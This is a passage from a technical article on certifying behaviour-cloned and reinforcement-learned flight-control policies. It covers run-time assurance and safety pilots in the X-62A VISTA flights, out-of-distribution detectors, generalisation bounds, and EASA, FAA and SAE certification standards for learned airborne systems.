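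With the same backup, a clone would also crash more often than a human pilot if it needed saving more often. Hobbs and colleagues put the backup's reliability at 98 per cent. Suppose this means that it prevents 98 of every 100 collisions that would otherwise happen. If a human pilot needs saving once in 100,000 flights, the aircraft hits the ground once in five million flights. If a clone needs saving once in 100 flights, the aircraft hits the ground once in 5,000.

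### Machine-learning agents in the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. In late 2022, the Air Force and the research agency DARPA began flying it with machine-learning agents. These flights are good evidence about the override system, which works the same way however a policy was trained. They do not show how well a cloned policy would fly, because the agents had learned largely by reinforcement learning.

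The aircraft's safety system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news outlet The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, a *safety trip* disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip things still appear to get worse for a moment before they slowly improve. The engineers did not change this system when they installed the agents, and Gray said no test was riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

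The team went from installing the agents to flying them in dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 in less than a year. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from meeting.

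The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but Kohler does not report how often the automatic limits disconnected an agent, or how closely the agents' flying matched their simulations. The software also changed between flights, so the 21 flights did not all test the same system. Even if 21 random flights of one fixed system had produced no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 13 per cent per flight, at 95 per cent confidence.

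The X-62A flights do show the practical advantage of run-time assurance. Because the safety system stayed the same and a pilot was on board, the team could fly new versions of the agents without first proving each one safe. Those proofs would have taken far longer than the test programme did.

### Later flights, from simulation to live sensors

Have Remy, a 2025 project by the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin, tested whether agents trained in simplified simulations could fly the real X-62A in a missile-evasion task. Engineers trained dozens of agents while randomly varying the simulated conditions, hoping the real aircraft would behave like some mixture of the variations. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five of them flew the aircraft in about six flights that autumn, according to the magazine Aerospace America.

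The agents flew a real aircraft against simulated missiles. The crew took back control once an agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded the safety limits. Most agents flew the expected manoeuvres, such as rolling upside down and pulling, but one started a left turn by banking right and pushing the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats. A conventional load monitor would permit this as long as the negative g stayed within limits, even though no fighter pilot would normally turn that way.

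Participants told Aerospace America that the agents had transferred successfully from simulation to flight. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) calls the transfer robust and reports over 100 test points. Neither account gives figures for how much real flight differed from simulation or how many times an agent exceeded a limit. Lockheed Martin also tested monitoring algorithms that measure how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. Its engineers could recreate in the simulator what they had seen in flight and send a corrected agent to the aircraft within hours.

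In April 2026, the X-62A flew with live sensor data in a test called HAVE HEAT. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that an agent used an infrared sensor to find a T-38 jet and made 27 intercepts in eight flights. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs, which have only the faults that engineers choose to include.

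A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested improved safety rules to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by their users. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, says the team also installed an agent from an outside developer. Run-time assurance is clearly useful here, since the operator may know very little about how such an agent works.

By July 2026, an agent was also flying a standard F-16 fitted with an add-on kit, without changing the jet's core software. DARPA (2026) says a pilot can switch between human and AI control. In all these programmes, the final backup was a person in the cockpit. An uncrewed aircraft would need an automatic backup that could fly it home, or at least keep it safe until someone on the ground took over.

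### What a hazard analysis found

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) analysed how such a system could fail in a hypothetical flight test, Have Leash. In the test, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a human-piloted leader.

The plan had three layers of protection. A filter would adjust the network's commands to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the test area. A separate monitor would hand control to the safety pilot if the aircraft exceeded limits on quantities such as angle of attack, airspeed and load. The safety pilot could also take over at any time.

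The team traced each signal between the parts and asked what would happen if it were missing, wrong, early or late. They found that the system needed a check before the network was switched on, because the filter might have no safe command available if the wingman started too close to the leader or to the boundary of the test area. Their design runs this check before the settings reach the filter, so the pilot can correct them.

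The layers can also interfere with each other. A hard turn to avoid the leader might exceed the second monitor's limits and trigger a handover during the escape. The filter therefore has to work within those limits, and the team did not settle how much margin the filter would need to avoid frequent handovers.

The filter would not keep the wingman out of the leader's jet wash or within the safety pilot's view, so the pilot had to know this and watch for both problems. If the filter failed, it would send an error signal and control would pass to the pilot automatically.

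The analysis lists 14 common causes of trouble, including loss of GPS, communications or sensors. In the proposed design, the network, the filter and the second monitor all receive the same position reports, so a plausible but wrong report of the leader's position could cause errors in all three. Hobbs and colleagues recommend that both aircraft check whether each reported value is reasonable, but this may not catch an error of a few hundred feet.

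### Can the system recognise unfamiliar inputs?

An *out-of-distribution detector* is a monitor that estimates whether the policy's current input resembles its training data, whereas a safe-set monitor takes no account of what the policy has learned. The detector could warn at 900 ft/s and 20,000 feet, where a clone trained only at 600 ft/s may be about to make a mistake while the aircraft is still in no danger.

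The simplest detector measures the distance from the current state to the training data. Checking each variable separately is not enough. In level flight, a faster aircraft needs a lower angle of attack, so high airspeed combined with a high angle of attack may be unfamiliar even if each value is common. The *Mahalanobis distance* accounts for this:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average training state and Σ describes how the variables vary together. Suppose airspeed and angle of attack have a correlation of −0.9. A state with airspeed 1.5 standard deviations above average and angle of attack 1.5 below has a distance of about 1.5. If both are 1.5 above average, the distance is 6.7. The formula works best when the data form a single cluster. If a clone learned from flights at 600 and 900 ft/s, the average is 750, and the detector would rate that speed as perfectly familiar even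 though no training flight used it.

An *ensemble* uses several clones trained on the same recordings from different random starting points. The clones usually agree in conditions the recordings cover and may disagree elsewhere, so disagreement is a warning that the aircraft may be outside those conditions. But agreement doesn't prove the clones are right. If all the recordings came from aircraft of the same weight, every clone could make the same mistake in a heavier one.

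A network can also learn to predict its own uncertainty by giving a range for the expert's command instead of a single value. This range captures how much the expert's commands varied in similar states. In an unfamiliar state, the network extrapolates the range as well as the command, so it can give a narrow range around a wrong command.

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to set a bound with a known failure rate. Suppose an engineer measures a clone's largest command error in each of 999 flights that were not used for training. The largest error in a new flight then has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the 990th smallest of these values. This guarantee holds for any network, but only if the new flight comes from the same mix of conditions as the other 999. It therefore does not cover flight at a new airspeed, where the engineer most needs it.

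The same calculation can set the alarm threshold for any of these detectors. It limits false alarms in familiar flights but not missed alarms in unfamiliar ones, because the engineer has no representative sample of unfamiliar flights.

A detector that checks the input 50 times a second and gives a false alarm once in 1,000 checks raises one every 20 seconds on average. To average no more than one false alarm in 100 hours, it could be wrong only once in 18 million checks. An engineer could require ten alarms in a row before switching to the backup controller, but this takes a fifth of a second, during which an aircraft in the 900 ft/s dive loses another 127 feet.

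Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not reliably detect danger, because unfamiliar conditions can be safe. If every demonstration flew east, a northward flight would be unfamiliar but no more dangerous. Baomar and Bentley's airliner autopilot held its altitude at an unfamiliar 32,000 feet after a demonstration at 10,000 feet.

A flight can be dangerous even when the policy's inputs resemble its training data, because those inputs may omit something important. Goktas Sever and colleagues' policy did not take weight as an input, so any detector using the same inputs may have classified the opening seconds of its failed flights in the heavier aircraft as normal. A jammed airspeed sensor is even harder to detect this way if it keeps reporting a speed from the middle of the training data.

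An unfamiliar input is therefore a good reason to warn the pilot or to make the safe-set monitor intervene earlier, but detecting one is a poor substitute for checking whether the backup controller can still save the aircraft.

### What the override cannot fix

The backup and the monitor need their own proof over the whole flight envelope, including the states a bad policy might steer the aircraft into. Engineers can use established clearance methods for this if the backup is a conventional controller. However, a backup that works in a dive may not work in a deep stall or a spin.

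The monitor's model of the aircraft can also be wrong in the same way as the policy's training data. Suppose the aircraft in the dive example carries 20 per cent more weight than the monitor assumes. At 600 ft/s, the wing can produce only about 4.2 g instead of 5 g, and the pull-up takes 989 feet instead of 790. The override would come about 200 feet too late. A careful engineer would plan for the heaviest permitted aircraft, but the monitor would then intervene too early in a light one.

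Sensor faults can cause both controllers to fail at once. If a faulty sensor reports 600 ft/s when the aircraft is diving at 900 ft/s, the monitor starts the recovery at 2,214 feet instead of 3,414. Separate sensors for the monitor reduce this risk, though ice or jamming may affect both sets.

Safety rules can also conflict. For example, an aircraft may have to leave its permitted airspace to avoid hitting the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most urgent threat first, as a human pilot would, and may therefore break the other rule. A single system that considers all threats together can find a better escape, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

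When the backup returns control to a clone after a recovery, the aircraft may be at an attitude, speed and height that no demonstration contained. A policy with a 50-sample history would also receive a record of the backup's manoeuvre instead of its own. The clone may immediately make another mistake, and the backup would have to take over again. The engineer could train the clone on recoveries or leave the backup in control for the rest of the flight.

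Even when every override works, the aircraft may not complete its task. If a policy dives towards the ground on every attempt at a Split-S, the backup controller would save the aircraft each time, but the aircraft would never complete the manoeuvre. Landing is harder to monitor because a fixed altitude floor would prevent every landing, so the monitor must instead judge whether the aircraft can still climb away. With such a system, *FalconWing*'s small aircraft might have climbed away safely on the two landing attempts that failed, but it would still have landed only eight times out of ten.

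## What do aviation authorities require of a learned controller?

An aircraft maker must persuade an aviation authority that a cloned policy is safe before putting it into service. The main authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), have published plans for machine learning, but by autumn 2026 neither had finished binding rules for it. The FAA has agreed how one company can show that a small neural network is acceptable, but that network only suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. A policy that moves the control surfaces would need much stronger evidence.

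### How serious is a flight-control failure?

Engineers give each aircraft function a *design assurance level*, or DAL, based on the worst harm its failure could cause. The level determines how much evidence the maker must produce. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets more objectives at the higher levels:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: normally the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
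| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or much more work for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

A policy with full control of the elevator would normally be level A, because one bad command near the ground can destroy the aircraft.

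### Why tracing code to requirements is not enough

DO-178C is used alongside ARP4754, which covers the aircraft and its systems. Under these standards, engineers break each requirement into more detailed ones, then link those to the code that implements them and the tests that check it. In a conventional autopilot, a requirement to keep the angle of attack below 29 degrees might lead to a few lines of code that compare the measured angle with a limit and reduce the pitch command.

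A cloned network also runs on ordinary code, but that code only multiplies and adds. The policy's behaviour comes from its parameters, which are learned from recordings. Goktas Sever and colleagues' F-16 clone has more than a million parameters. No identifiable group of them implements the angle-of-attack requirement. An engineer could verify every line of code and still not know whether the policy would stall the aircraft.

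At levels A to C, DO-178C also requires developers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. In a conventional program, low coverage reveals untested branches. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test of a neural network can reach 100 per cent coverage, because every input passes through all the neurons. A clone flown once, at 750 ft/s and 15,000 feet, could therefore reach full coverage without being tested at any other airspeed.

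EASA's approach is *learning assurance*, which applies the same discipline to the data and training. The maker must show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained network performs well enough, generalises to new inputs and is robust.

### Which European documents are binding?

Three EASA documents set out what this would involve, and none is a binding rule.

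| Document | Date | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | March 2024 | Guidance | Machine learning that assists people or works with them |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 | General standards for the same kinds of system |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance; comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |

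EASA states in Issue 2 that the paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", but the agency can refer to it in individual certification projects. According to EASA's AI roadmap, the agency already does so through *special conditions*, which are extra requirements that the maker of a specific design has to meet.

The 2025 proposal is closer to regulation. EASA wrote it in response to the European Union's AI Act, which is already law. But EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal must first link the 2025 proposal's general standards to the existing rules for particular parts of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of 10 September 2026, EASA had not answered the comments on the first proposal or issued the second.

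EASA also classifies systems by how much authority they have, separately from how dangerous a failure would be. Level 1 systems help a person decide, Level 2 systems act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention (EASA, 2026). A cloned autopilot would probably be Level 2 if a pilot supervised it and Level 3 if it flew an uncrewed aircraft unsupervised.

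Level 3 appears only in Proposed Issue 03, a draft that EASA (2026) says opens the way to operations in which the human is remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, describes one idea in it, which is to let an independent automatic system provide the oversight. A run-time monitor might qualify. The post also describes a one-level reduction in the required assurance for systems that make flying safer overall. The draft excludes the most catastrophic failures from this reduction, so it would be little help to a policy that controls the elevator.

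### How the W-shaped process works

Conventional development follows a V. Engineers work down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then back up through tests of larger and larger parts of the system. EASA adds a second V for learning, which turns the process into a W:

1. Engineers write the requirements for the learned function and define the conditions in which it must work.
2. They decide what data this calls for, collect it, check it and divide it into training, validation and test sets.
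3. They train the network and test it on the development computers.
4. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and check that its behaviour has not changed.
5. They install it in the complete system and test that system against the original requirements.

The network must not keep learning in flight. If an engineer retrains a clone after a bad landing, the new version needs its own evidence.

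### Writing down the domain of the F-16 clone

EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of its learned part. The ODD partly makes up for the loss of traceability, because an engineer who cannot trace a command to a requirement can still show that the policy issued it under conditions the maker had declared and tested.

Writing an ODD is difficult, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a method because, it says, developers have no further guidance on the subject. For the F-16 clone, a first draft might read:

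- The policy flies a Split-S or a Chandelle and nothing else.
- It starts from level trim at 600 to 900 ft/s and 10,000 to 20,000 feet.
- The aircraft has the same weight and balance as in training.
- Wind, turbulence, air temperature, sensor errors and delays stay within the limits covered by the simulations.

The altitude range is a problem because it covers only the altitudes at which manoeuvres start. At the steady pitch rate assumed earlier, a Split-S loses about 6,000 feet at 600 ft/s and 9,000 feet at 900 ft/s. If the ODD required the aircraft to stay above 10,000 feet throughout, the slower manoeuvre would have to start at 16,000 feet or higher and the faster one at 19,000 or higher, so most of the grid would be unusable for a Split-S. If the ODD extended down to 1,000 feet, the maker would need data on how the policy flies at those lower altitudes, including how it responds to a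 disturbance during the pull-out.

Separate ranges for airspeed and altitude also form a box whose corners may contain no demonstrations. At least 91 of the grid's 147 combinations may have none. The maker could exclude these combinations or argue that the policy interpolates safely, but it would have to identify them either way.

The policy also takes 50 consecutive samples as input, so its ODD should limit how quickly conditions change. A sudden loss of airspeed can produce a sequence unlike those in the training data even when every sample is within range.

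### What evidence would the objectives require?

EASA's Issue 2 sets out learning assurance as numbered objectives. The table shows how the main ones, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them, apply to the F-16 clone.

| What EASA asks for | Evidence for the F-16 clone | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, accurate and correctly labelled data (DM-07, DM-08) | A record of every training flight, checked against the ODD | A list of the conditions flown |
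| Performance on independent data (LM-02, LM-05) | Errors on whole flights kept out of training | A stated method of dividing the data, and results away from the centre of the grid |
| A numerical bound on generalisation (LM-04) | A limit on the error in new flights from the same domain | Any such bound |
| Robustness | Flights with gusts, noisy or late sensor readings, and different weights | Evidence of safe margins; with added weight, the version for the second aircraft completed neither manoeuvre |
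| No loss of performance on the aircraft's computer (LM-06) | Matching flights with the original and converted networks | A version for an aircraft computer |

The original team was doing research and did not try to certify the policy, but its data show how hard some of these objectives are to meet.

Completeness and representativeness, for example, can conflict. Data are complete if they cover the whole ODD and representative if they match how often each condition occurs in service. Flights spread evenly over the grid may be complete, but they are unrepresentative if most manoeuvres start near 650 ft/s. A maker that collected only typical flights would have too few at high speed and low altitude, where the elevator is most powerful.

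The labels, which are the commands that the network should copy, are another problem. Confidence-DAgger sometimes stored the clone's own command instead of the expert's, and an auditor would have to treat those labels as suspect. The expert's commands could also be wrong near Mach 0.84 if the F-16 model leaves out shock-wave effects.

### What does a generalisation bound say?

A simple bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. Suppose an elevator moves 25 degrees each way, so that a command can never be more than 50 degrees wrong. An engineer measures the clone's average elevator error in each of n new expert flights, chosen at random from those expected in service. With 95 per cent confidence,

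true average error ≤ measured average error + 50 × √(ln 20 / 2n)

The added allowance is about 8 degrees with 56 test flights and 35 degrees with three. The F-16 test set contains roughly three flights if the team kept whole flights together. Reducing the allowance to half a degree takes about 15,000 test flights.

Samples a fraction of a second apart in the F-16 simulations are nearly the same, so it would be wrong to count all 39,480 as independent tests. Doing so could give an allowance of only 0.3 degrees.

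The bound also limits only the average command error in states that the expert reaches. It does not rule out a rare large error or predict where the clone's errors will take the aircraft. The engineer could instead let the clone fly and score each complete flight. The formula would then apply to the score, but only for flights drawn from the same mix of conditions as the scored flights.

Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a project in the European Union's Horizon Europe research programme, studied practical methods for showing generalisation, data completeness and robustness, partly to find workable ways of meeting the generalisation objective. For a cloned policy, those methods would have to bound how the aircraft flies as well as what the policy commands.

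The engineer also has to compare complete flights when checking the converted network, because small errors can build up. Suppose rounding on the aircraft's computer changes each command slightly and adds 0.001 degrees of pitch error per step. A comparison on recorded inputs would not reveal this. If existing errors also grow by 2 per cent per step, the original and converted networks would be about 7 degrees apart in pitch after 250 steps.

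### Do rules for supervised learning suit a policy that flies?

A behaviour-cloned policy counts as supervised learning because it learns from recorded pairs of states and commands. Issue 2 therefore covers its training method, but a policy that learned the same manoeuvre by trial and error is not covered until Proposed Issue 03. In flight, though, each policy's commands determine what it observes next, and the objectives for supervised learning were not designed to address this.

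One of EASA's examples in Issue 2 is a network that detects damage in X-ray images. The network's output doesn't affect the damage, so an engineer can collect realistic test images before training starts. A cloned policy's operating conditions include states produced by its own mistakes, which the engineer can discover only by flying it. Retraining changes those states again, so the W-shaped process has to become a loop in which the engineer flies the policy, adds data, retrains and repeats the checks.

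*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, a framework for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe, to reinforcement learning by making it iterative. The paper demonstrates the process on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. The same iterative structure would suit a clone trained with DAgger.

A clone can leave its ODD through its own bad flying, for instance by letting the airspeed fall below 600 ft/s, whereas a network that reads X-rays leaves its domain when somebody gives it an unusual image. Requiring good performance inside the ODD is therefore not enough for a clone. The maker would also have to show that the policy keeps the aircraft inside the ODD, or that a backup takes over in time.

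The W-shaped process ends with tests of the complete system, where the usual requirements for stability margins and flight tests still apply. These would expose many bad clones. But the learning objectives are supposed to add confidence between the tested conditions, and low error on recorded data adds very little for a policy that controls an aircraft.

### The joint standard stops at level C

Makers would like one standard that both authorities accept, as both accept DO-178C. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one. The standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, uses the same W-shaped process.

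According to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition of the standard covers only networks trained by supervised learning that stay fixed in service. A maker cannot use it if the safety assessment puts the learned part above level C. The slides gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The committee plans to publish a gap analysis for reinforcement learning by 30 June 2027, and much of it should be relevant to cloned policies.

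Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was concerned about whether the draft would arrive in time for its rulemaking. The FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on how the maker develops the network and too little on the finished network. That objection has some merit for cloned policies, since a carefully documented process can still produce one that becomes unstable at 900 ft/s.

ARP4754 might allow a way around the level C limit. If two independent components must both go wrong to cause a catastrophe, the maker can develop one to level A and the other to as low as level C. A run-time assurance system could therefore have a conventional monitor and backup at level A and a cloned policy at level C.

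It is uncertain whether an authority would accept this. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA allows no reduction just because a network is part of a larger system. The maker would have to prove that the backup is independent, which would be difficult if both controllers relied on the same airspeed sensor. EASA has also said that it will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B, so the backup cannot contain a network.

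### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Its 2024 roadmap, which still appears to be its main policy, recommends using existing processes wherever they work and starting with low-risk functions. It separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which change in service, and puts learned systems first.

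The maker of a new kind of system can propose its own way of showing compliance. If the FAA agrees, it records the method in an *Issue Paper*. Collins Aerospace did this for Recommended Cruise Level, a function in which a compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The company described the network, its ODD, the source of its training data, and the training method, and supplied test results. The FAA approved the Issue Paper.

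The function is level D, which appears to be the highest level at which an authority has agreed how to approve a learned airborne function. At level D, DO-178C does not require the measure of code coverage that a single test of a neural network can satisfy. A pilot also has plenty of time at cruising altitude to reject a poor suggestion. A clone pulling out of a Split-S would not be level D, so the coverage requirement would apply, and a pilot would not have time to reject a poor command.

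Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's initial policy would also limit those to level C or below. Machine-learning agents flew a real fighter, the X-62A, but only as an experiment with a safety pilot aboard, so their flights did not establish an assurance level.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed six characteristics of a trained network that makers should turn into requirements. Four of them concern the size of its errors, the confidence in its outputs and how well the data cover its inputs:

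- *Precision* is how closely its outputs match the data used to build it.
- *Expected error* is a statistical measure of its error in use.
- *Level of confidence* is a statistical estimate of how good its output is.
- *Data completeness* means that the data cover all valid inputs.

The other two are its *sensitivity* to small changes in the input and its *behaviour* inside and outside the ODD.

Sensitivity is the most useful of the six for judging a clone's stability, because an engineer can combine it with a model of the aircraft to calculate whether errors shrink. But the same sensitivity can be safe at one airspeed and cause instability at another, so the maker would also have to set a requirement for the closed loop.

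The FAA and EASA may eventually agree on a standard. In June 2026 they announced regular leadership reviews of their work on certification and flight-deck automation, according to *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026). Until they agree, a maker may have to prepare separate evidence for each.

### Run-time assurance under the US military criteria

US military aircraft have their own airworthiness handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C. In *Bridging the Gap* (2023), Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues examined whether a neural controller could satisfy parts of it with an active set invariance filter, which adjusts dangerous commands just enough to keep the aircraft safe.

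The handbook assumes that engineers can verify the controller directly. In simplified form, its reasoning is

verified controller + verified vehicle → safe aircraft

For a large neural network, the first part is impractical. Rowanhill and colleagues replace it with

simpler checks on the controller + verified filter + simpler checks on the vehicle → safe aircraft

They set this out as an *assurance argument*, a tree of claims in which evidence supports each of the lowest claims. The main claim is that the combined system stays safe even when the network gives an unsafe command.

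They found two criteria in the handbook's sections on system safety and software (14 and 15) that a complex network could not easily meet by the usual methods. Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan to verify all the functions of the combined system, and they found no particular limit on using their argument to meet it. Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazards, and their argument works only for hazards that the filter prevents. For example, a filter that enforces a minimum altitude would provide evidence about hitting the ground but not about entering a deep stall.

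The argument needs 51 pieces of evidence, including mathematical proofs, checks on the aircraft model, limits on outside disturbances and measurements of delay. The maker must also show that the filter can satisfy all its safety constraints at once, so verifying an altitude limit and an airspace limit separately would not be enough.

This is a plan for meeting two criteria, worked out for a general design, and no authority has used it to certify an aircraft.

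Rowanhill and colleagues did not have time to analyse sections 4 and 6 of the handbook, which cover systems and control behaviour. Those sections could be harder for a cloned policy to satisfy. A clone that rocked continually in pitch might never get close enough to a safety limit to trigger the filter, but a military authority could still reject the way it flew.
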